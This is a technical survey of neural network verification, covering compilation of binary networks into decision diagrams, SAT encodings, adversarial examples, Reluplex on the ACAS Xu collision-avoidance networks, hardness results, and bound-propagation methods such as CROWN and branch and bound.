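A network whose inputs and activations are all on or off computes a Boolean function, so it can be translated exactly into logic. The practical problem is finding a form of that function that people or computers can use. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) translated each threshold unit into a decision diagram and then combined the diagrams. Such a diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order, and its branches merge wherever the rest of the decision is the same.

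One of their examples is a unit that fires when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

The diagram tests A and B first. If both are on, the unit fires, and if both are off, it does not, whatever C is. If only one is on, the unit fires exactly when C is off. Four decision points are enough: one for A, two for B and one for C. The function is also an M-of-N rule, "at least two of A, B and not-C". The three weights differ in size, but not by enough to change any output.

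The same merging explains why the 21-input majority needs only 121 decision points. Evaluation stops once 11 on inputs or 11 off inputs have been read. Each decision point therefore corresponds to a pair of counts, both between 0 and 10, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. The size depends on the representation, and the OR of ANDs for the same function has 352,716 terms.

The type of decision diagram can also greatly affect its size. Ordinary diagrams branch on one input at a time, while sentential decision diagrams branch on whole formulas. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves the difference in size using a function that counts the active inputs and returns the value of the input whose position equals that count. The function's ordinary diagrams grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while its sentential diagrams grow only polynomially.

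Shi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with smooth units to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. They then replaced the smooth units with threshold units and compiled the network into a sentential diagram. The threshold network was 98.74 per cent accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. The diagram gives the same output as the threshold network for all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

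With such a diagram, a computer can answer questions that no amount of testing could settle, such as how many pixels must be flipped to change an image's label. In an ordinary decision diagram, the calculation starts from the end points. An end point gets the value 0 if its label differs from the image's and infinity if it is the same. Each node then takes the smaller of two numbers, which are the value of the branch that matches the image's actual pixel and the value of the opposite branch plus 1. The value at the top is the number of pixels that separate the image from the nearest image with a different label.

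Shi and colleagues compared two networks that classify images as ones or twos, trained from different random starting points. Their accuracies were close, at 98.18 and 96.93 per cent. Averaged over every possible image, it took 11.77 pixel flips to change the first network's answer and 3.62 to change the second's. Almost all possible images look like noise, though, and on the test images the averages were much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

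### What still grows exponentially

Equal weights keep a diagram small because different sets of inputs often give the same total. With arbitrary real weights, nearly every set can have its own total. The best general bound for a single unit with n inputs is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, or 2^128 for 256 pixels, although actual diagrams are often much smaller. If the weights and threshold are integers whose absolute values add up to W, about n × W nodes are enough.

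Multiplying real weights by a power of ten and rounding them gives integers, but each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues tried this on single units with 256 inputs that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. Accuracy was about 97.8 per cent with one digit of precision and 98.6 per cent with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding therefore loses little accuracy here, but the diagram is exact only for the rounded unit, so a proof about it does not necessarily hold for the original.

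Combining units also makes the computation grow rapidly, because joining two sentential diagrams with AND or OR can take time proportional to the product of their sizes, and a network requires many such steps. The 5,900-node diagram came from a network with only two small convolutional layers and one output unit, so its modest size is weak evidence about larger networks.

### Binarised networks and satisfiability

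Binarised networks avoid the problem of unequal weights because every weight and activation in them is 1 or −1. An input then contributes 1 to a unit's sum if it matches the sign of its weight, and −1 if it doesn't. With m matches among n inputs, the sum is

m − (n − m) = 2m − n.

The unit fires when 2m − n is at least its threshold θ, which means m must be at least (n + θ)/2. Every unit is therefore exactly an M-of-N rule, without the averaging that Towell and Shavlik needed.

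Such rules can also be written as short formulas for a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. One introduces extra variables for statements such as "at least 5 of the first 12 inputs match". That statement is determined by two statements about the first 11 inputs and the value of the twelfth. A 21-input majority needs at most 21 × 11 = 231 of these variables. As with ReLU networks, one then joins the formulas for all units with the negated property, and any solution is a counterexample.

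In 2018, Nina Narodytska and colleagues verified medium-sized binarised networks for image classification by translating them into satisfiability problems. Postovan and Erașcu note in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) that those networks had no convolutional layers and handled only simple images of digits.

The formula stays short, but finding a solution can take exponential time. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that reverses the translation, from formulas to networks. Its designer turned 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden units. A verifier that was fast on every such network would also solve the formulas quickly, and no known solver is fast on all formulas.

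A solver can handle more networks than a compiled diagram can, but it provides much less information. Each run of a solver settles one question, such as whether a particular image has a counterexample within a given distance. Computing the average distance over all images requires counting solutions, which is harder in general but easy once a diagram has been compiled.

The traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP 2025, which classify German road signs into 43 types, roughly indicate the size of networks that researchers now try to verify.

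| Image size | Parameters | Of these, real-valued | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

The fully binary network is by far the least accurate, but it also has the smallest input images, so the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap is due to binarisation. The two more accurate networks are not purely Boolean, because they contain real-valued scaling layers and Postovan and Erașcu left the input to the first layer unbinarised. Binarising it would have reduced accuracy too much.

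These networks are hard to verify. None of the tools that competed in 2022 could handle them. In 2023 the most successful tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 39 of 45 robustness queries within eight minutes each, but three answers drew penalties because they were wrong or lacked a counterexample. The other 36 may include counterexamples as well as proofs of robustness, so the networks were not necessarily robust in all 36 cases.

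### Inputs that fix the answer

A formal explanation of a network's decision is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Darwiche's group computes such sets from compiled diagrams. João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and others instead call a solver repeatedly. They start with every input fixed and release them one at a time. If the solver finds that the answer could then change, they fix that input again. Otherwise, they leave it free.

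The explanation found depends on the order in which inputs are released. Suppose the 21-input majority unit fires with 15 inputs on. Any 11 of those 15 guarantee that it fires, so the same decision has 1,365 correct and minimal explanations. Finding the smallest set is harder when minimal sets differ in size.

For one handwritten zero, the shortest explanation that Shi and colleagues found was three white pixels. If those three are white, which is true of an eighth of all possible images, the network classifies the image as a zero whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues could therefore fill in the other pixels so that the image looked like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. Starting from an image of a one, they also made an image that looked like a zero but was classified as a one. They concluded that the network had learned only which pixels best separate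 the digits in the training set, not the conceptual difference between them.

Such an explanation is a worst-case guarantee about the network. It is useful because it exposed a defect that was not apparent from the network's 98.74 per cent accuracy. But it does not describe how the network usually produces its output. It does not account for the way many pixels vary together in ordinary images, and it leaves out the hidden units.

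### Whether an exact equivalent is an explanation

Logical equivalence is not enough to make a description an explanation. A network's list of weights is exactly equivalent to the network, but it does not explain the network. The majority unit is a less trivial example, because "at least 11 of 21" is far more useful to a person than the OR of ANDs, although the two are logically equivalent.

People don't have to read the diagram to use it, because they can use it to answer questions about the network, and the answers can be short and informative. In the network for zeros and ones, for example, the diagram showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image never affects the answer, whatever the image. Shi and colleagues traced this to a filter in the second layer whose output made no difference to the result. The diagram can answer questions about inputs, outputs and which parts matter,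 but not about what a part represents, because its nodes refer only to pixels and to other nodes.

Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced logic-gate networks in 2022. In a trained network, each unit computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of its two inputs. During training, each unit computes a weighted mixture of all 16, with continuous operations replacing the gates so that gradient descent can be used. For example, the product a × b replaces "a and b". After training, each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight.

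The trained network is then a logic circuit, so no translation or approximation is needed. A reader can state exactly when each gate outputs 1, but the gates have no names for what they detect. In the promoter network, the names came from biologists, who had them before training began. In a logic-gate network, training chooses the functions, and finding out whether a gate deep in the circuit detects a wheel requires other methods.

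## Exact proofs for small networks (2010 to 2017)

Compiling a network into a decision diagram or a satisfiability problem works when each activation is either on or off. The networks that transformed image recognition in the early 2010s had continuous activations, and researchers judged them mainly by their accuracy on test images. In December 2013 a group from Google, New York University and other institutions showed that high test accuracy guaranteed little about how a network would classify other images.

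### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a network f and a wrong label l, the task is to find the shortest change r such that

f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an optimisation method that approximates it. The method succeeded on every image they tried, in every network, and the changes were almost invisible. With an average distortion of about 0.0065, they made AlexNet, a leading network for classifying photographs, label a series of pictures as ostriches. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

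Random changes of the same size do almost no harm. One network for handwritten digits made errors on only 1.54 per cent of test images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even noise that made the digits hardly readable left about half of them correctly classified. A tester who tries random variations of an image will therefore almost never find the ones the network misclassifies. Real networks thus have a counterpart to the artificial spike between two test values, which any number of tests can miss.

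Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel may change by 0.01. If every pixel changes in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically changes by √784 × 0.001 = 0.028, which is 28 times smaller.

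An attacker may not need access to the network under attack. Szegedy and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and made adversarial images for the first. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the images fooled the second classifier 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size.

These attacks could show that a network was fragile, but a failed attack could not show that it was robust, because the optimiser might have missed an adversarial example. To try to rule such examples out, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a difference between two inputs. The eight bounds they list, between 2.75 and 11, multiply to about 790,000, so a change of length 0.01 in the image could shift the outputs by almost 8,000. The calculation is sound, but the result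 is far too loose to prove anything useful. Later work on bound propagation tackled this problem directly.

### The first verified network

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method for proving properties of continuous networks in 2010. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey of the field, treats their paper as its starting point. They tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network had one hidden layer of three units and was trained on 141 examples. They wanted to prove that the predicted position always stays within a safe region.

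The network's units computed smooth curves, which solvers for linear constraints cannot handle, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced the network with a relaxation made of linear pieces. When the solver found a counterexample to the relaxation, they ran the real network on it. If the real output was acceptable, the counterexample was spurious, and they refined the pieces and tried again. They also added spurious counterexamples to the training data, which made the network safer.

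A blog post on the method, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), raises two good objections besides the network's tiny size. Geometry alone gives the position of the hand, so the network is unnecessary. And an engineer who wants an output to stay within a range can clamp it to that range. Proofs are more valuable for properties that relate outputs to inputs, such as local robustness, which no fixed limit on the output can enforce.

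### One linear problem per case

For ReLU networks, the linear pieces are exact. A ReLU is off if its weighted sum is negative and on otherwise. If we fix the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear formula, and the conditions for those states are linear inequalities. Fast linear programming algorithms can then determine whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a common solution. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that in a network without ReLUs, each of the usual verification questions is a single linear program.

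Case splitting solves one such program for each combination of states. Take again the small network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2 and the specification y ≤ 1.5.

Since x is never negative, the first unit is always on (at x = 0 both states give the same value). Only the second unit can change its state, and it does so at x = 1. That leaves two cases:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 1.
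- For x from 1 to 2, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Neither case allows an output above 1.5, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs.

Solvers for mixed-integer programs, which combine linear constraints with whole-number variables, can do the same with a switch d that must be 0 or 1. Write z for the second unit's sum, x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, and h for its output. The constraints are

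h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d and h ≤ z + 1 − d.

The constraints force h = z when d = 1 and h = 0 when d = 0. This encoding needs bounds on every unit's sum, and Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that such bounds are guaranteed only if the specification bounds every input.

The difficulty is the number of cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these are impossible. In the small network, for example, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both at least 1 and at most 0. A practical solver has to discard such combinations in large groups rather than one by one.

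### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most splits by postponing them. It built on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with trial values that satisfy all the equations but may break some of the limits on individual variables. It repairs one broken limit at a time, which may break others, until none is left. If it reaches one it cannot repair, the constraints have no solution.

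Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output. It temporarily allows f to differ from ReLU(b) and treats the difference as one more violation to repair. The paper's example is a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output y. The task is to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero.

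| Repair | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y and f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ differs from ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ differs from −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without a single split.

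Reluplex can also often prove, with few or no splits, that no solution exists, because it keeps deriving tighter limits. In the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), a counterexample would need y above 1.5. The first unit is always on, so y = x − f₂, where f₂ is the second unit's output. Since f₂ is never negative, x must exceed 1.5. The input range alone left the second unit's state open, but this tighter limit on x means the unit must be on. Then y = x − (x − 1) = 1, which contradicts y > 1.5, so the property holds.

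When repairs to one ReLU keep failing, Reluplex splits on it, considering its active and inactive states separately. Katz and colleagues chose a limit of five repairs by experiment. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs tightened the bounds enough to fix the states of all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused a contradiction, it undoes the three later splits at once.

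For speed, the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Their algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but when the program reports that a property holds, that result is slightly weaker than a mathematical proof.

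### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Its developers trained neural networks to imitate the table, and the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

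There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

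The ten properties and their results were as follows. "Clear" means clear of conflict, and the hours are totals across the networks where Reluplex finished.

| | Situation | Required | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23.0 |
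| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 | – |
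| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear" or weak left | Violated by 1 | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

Of the 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. On eight easier queries with a limit of four hours each, Gurobi, the best of the general-purpose solvers, solved three, while Reluplex solved each of the eight within 93 seconds. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with only about 10 to 20 hidden units.

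The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network differed from the lookup table, as simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear" can score badly after an earlier turn even if the intruder is far away. Property 2 had therefore been specified wrongly, which Reluplex could not have detected.

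The proofs are also narrower than the short descriptions suggest. In property 3, "straight ahead" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of the aircraft's own course, so the proof does not cover an intruder at 1,400 feet. Even together, the ten properties do not imply that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left proving that to future work. Aviation certification requires much more than proofs about the network.

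Specifications were unusually easy to write for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and the lookup table provided a reference for the right advice. Researchers could state useful properties without knowing what any hidden unit represents, and the proofs did not reveal it either. In image networks, Szegedy and colleagues had found that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units.

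ACAS Xu remains a standard test for verifiers. In the version that Kaulen and colleagues describe for VNN-COMP 2025, tools check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 queries. Each query has a limit of 116 seconds so that the whole set fits into six hours. In 2017, checking property 6 alone took more than two days.

### A Boolean formula as a ReLU network

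Reluplex can still be very slow in the worst case, and the same is probably true of every complete verifier. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

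The standard way to prove this is to turn Boolean formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses joined by AND, where each clause is an OR of variables or negated variables. Deciding whether some assignment makes the whole formula true is NP-complete even if every clause has only three parts. Sälzer and Lange give a construction with one hidden layer:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
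2. Each clause becomes one ReLU. For "p or q or not r" it is ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which on inputs of 0 and 1 is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
3. Each variable also gets two ReLUs, ReLU(½ − p) and ReLU(p − ½). Their sum is the distance of p from ½, which reaches ½ only if p is exactly 0 or 1.
4. The output adds up the distances and subtracts the clause units.

With v variables, the output reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the specification "the output stays below v/2" holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

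Two variables and shorter clauses are enough for an example. The formula "(p or q) and (not p or q) and (p or not q)" becomes

y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(q − p),

where each distance stands for its two ReLUs. At p = q = 1 all the clause units are 0 and y = 1, so the specification y < 1 is violated, and the counterexample is the satisfying assignment. A fourth clause, "not p or not q", makes the formula unsatisfiable. It subtracts ReLU(p + q − 1), and then y never rises above 0, whatever values between 0 and 1 the inputs take.

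For a formula with c clauses and v variables, the network has c + 2v hidden units, the same number as in SAT ReLU, the VNN-COMP benchmark made from random formulas. The benchmark's designer knows in advance which formulas are satisfiable, so a wrong result reveals a bug in the verifier even when no other tool gives a different answer.

Sälzer and Lange wrote their version because the original proof reached the right conclusion but had gaps. To force inputs towards 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues had required that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and a small number ε. But this requirement excludes nothing. Even x = ½ is allowed, because the expression is 0 there. They had also used the counterexample itself as the short certificate without showing that one with few enough digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off states of the ReLUs as the certificate. Given those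 states, only a linear program remains to be solved, and known results on linear programs imply that a counterexample with few enough digits exists.

### What this means for a trained network

If verification is NP-complete, no complete verifier can be fast on every ReLU network unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. The theorem concerns how running time grows over an unlimited family of networks, and its proof needs only the networks that encode difficult formulas, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify.

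Verification remains hard under the obvious realistic restrictions on networks. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when all weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete even for deep networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, although it is easy for networks with one unit per layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that even approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard.

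In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tested mathematically whether the difficult networks depend on delicate coincidences among their weights, which training would hardly ever produce. He added random noise of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. He started from formulas in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. In his encoding, the largest output is at least m/60 above a threshold in the first case and at least m/60 below it in the second. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than this margin, so the chance that it changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was always right and fast on average over the noise would therefore solve hard formulas. Soltanalian stresses that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks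 are hard to verify, since they need not resemble an encoded formula, with or without noise.

In practice, verification time depends more on how many ReLUs can be either on or off within the specified region than on the total number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that verification is fast if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, and a ReLU that is always on or always off within the region adds no cases. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splits were nested at most 69 deep on average for any property, although each network had 300 ReLUs. A larger region leaves more ReLUs that can be either on or off. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness within a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but needed about four hours for a distance of 0.1.

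Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. Kaulen and colleagues describe a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units have open states. For instance, a unit that passes on x for x between 0 and 2 is always on, but one could replace it with

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1,

which gives the same value and contains two ReLUs that both change state at x = 1. The cost of a proof thus depends partly on how training happened to arrange the weights. For image classifiers such as AlexNet, which has two layers of 4,096 units each, far too many states could be open for the exact methods of 2017.

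## Bounding the outputs of larger networks (2018 to 2026)

Bounding methods leave most ReLU states undecided and compute a range that contains every possible output. This takes about as much work as running the network a few times, so it is feasible for networks with millions of weights. But the range may be too wide to prove anything, as it was when Szegedy and colleagues multiplied their layer bounds for AlexNet. Since 2018, researchers have found ways to narrow the range and to split the problem where the range is still too wide.

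### Intervals

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. In a weighted sum, a positive weight keeps the limits in order and a negative weight swaps them, since −3a is largest when a is smallest. If the inputs zⱼ lie between lⱼ and uⱼ, the upper limit of the sum is

b + (the sum of wⱼuⱼ over positive weights) + (the sum of wⱼlⱼ over negative weights).

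Exchanging l and u gives the lower limit. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

Take the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2 and the specification y ≤ 1.5:

- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown", although y never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require both ReLU(x) = 2, which happens only at x = 2, and ReLU(x − 1) = 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. The intervals give the range of each unit separately and don't capture that both units depend on the same x.

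### Lines around a ReLU

Linear relaxation tracks that dependence. Huan Zhang and colleagues published one such method, CROWN, in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published another, DeepPoly, in 2019. Both methods enclose each ReLU between two straight lines.

Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is exactly z, and if u is at most 0, it is exactly 0. Only an open ReLU, one with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation:

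αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the bend at zero, and any slope from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph.

The verifier finds an upper limit for the output by working backwards from the last layer. It replaces each open ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. This leaves a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over a box is easy to compute.

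In the example, ReLU(x) is always on, so y = x − ReLU(x − 1). The remaining ReLU is open, with l = −1 and u = 1, and it has a negative coefficient, so the lower line applies:

y ≤ x − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives an upper limit of 2, no better than before, while a slope of 1 gives the true maximum, 1. Any slope of at least 0.5 is enough to prove the property. For the lower limit, the verifier uses the upper line, x/2, and gets y ≥ x − x/2 ≥ 0, which is also exact.

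A common rule is to choose whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves less area between the lines. Here both leave an area of 1, so the rule doesn't determine which slope to use, even though the proof's success depends on it. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that it optimises the bounds of the inner layers and of the output together. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping the optimisation early can make the bound looser but not wrong.

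Other tools, including CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes, which are sets defined by a centre and shared error terms. In the usual version, the two lines around an open ReLU are parallel. In the example, both have slope 0.5, which gives y ≤ 1.5, just enough for the proof.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, splitting again wherever a bound is still too loose. This method, called branch and bound, resembles the case splitting in Reluplex, but the verifier uses quickly computed bounds to dismiss most cases long before every ReLU has a fixed state.

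Suppose the verifier had chosen slope 0 in the example and then split on ReLU(x − 1). If the unit is on, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. If it is off, y = x and x is at most 1. But a procedure that maximises y = x over the original box would again get 2, because it ignores the new condition. A technique called β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound, multiplied by a number β ≥ 0. Since 1 − x is never negative in this case,

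y = x ≤ x + β(1 − x).

With β = 1, the right-hand side equals 1 for every x. The program finds good values of β by gradient methods, as it does for the slopes, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. Once every open ReLU has a fixed state, the best β values make the bound exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. The number of cases can still grow exponentially.

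A verifier can also split the inputs. Plain intervals prove the example with three pieces:

| x between | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

Splitting input ranges works well for a handful of inputs, but a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving each range once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

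Splitting the inputs helps considerably on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs: crude bounds with splitting proved more properties than good bounds without it. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 186 queries, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Konstantin Kaulen entered a simple baseline, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, but never splits. It proved 54 properties. Agate, which used only intervals but split the inputs, proved 85.

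α,β-CROWN found proofs for 127 of 200 queries about image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while SuperSimple found none. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

Errors in the bounds of one layer carry over to the next, and they can grow quickly. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = a + b and t = a − b, and the next recovers a and b as (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2. Interval arithmetic gives limits of −2 and 2 for s and t, and the same limits for the recovered a and b, which is double their true range. After ten such pairs of layers, the limits are −1,024 and 1,024.

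Linear bounds would be exact here, because they express s and t in terms of a and b, and the terms cancel. With ReLUs between the layers, loose interval bounds can also prevent the analysis from recognizing that a ReLU is always on. Suppose the network adds 3 to every sum, which keeps every ReLU on, and the next layer subtracts the 3. In the first pair of layers, interval analysis correctly places s + 3 between 1 and 5. In the second pair, it places s + 3 between −1 and 7, so it can no longer tell that the ReLU is always on.

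Linear methods lose precision at open ReLUs. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of an open ReLU with input limits l and u is a triangle of area −l·u/2. If both limits are twice as far from zero as necessary, the area is four times as large, which loosens the limits computed for later layers. The computed output range of a deep network with standard training may therefore be wide even if its true outputs barely change.

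### The convex relaxation barrier

Some properties remain out of reach however well a verifier chooses its lines. Take

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1.

The largest output is 2, for example at a = b = 1. Both sums range from −2 to 2, so the upper line for each ReLU is (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ a + 2, which is at most 3. Interval bounds give at most 4. The bound from the lines is loose at a = 1, b = 0, where both sums are 1, so each ReLU outputs 1 but its upper line gives 1.5.

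No other convex region around a single ReLU would help. Any such region must contain the ends of the graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and therefore the line between them, which passes through (1, 1.5). So no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex region can prove y ≤ 2.5, even though the bound is true. Hadi Salman and colleagues studied this limit, called the convex relaxation barrier, in 2019.

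There are two ways past it. Splitting both ReLUs gives four linear cases, none of which exceeds 2. Alternatively, a verifier can add an inequality that links several units, called a cut. In the example, the cut

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ a + 1

holds for all allowed a and b, and it proves y ≤ 2 at once. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that α,β-CROWN had begun to derive cuts from cases it had already verified during branch and bound. Good cuts reduce the number of cases, but finding all the useful ones would amount to solving the original problem, which is NP-complete.

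### What intervals can certify

How well intervals work depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. For x between 0 and 2, the example network computes the same function as

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Here 1 − x lies between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, and so does y. Intervals now give the exact range of y and prove the property without splitting.

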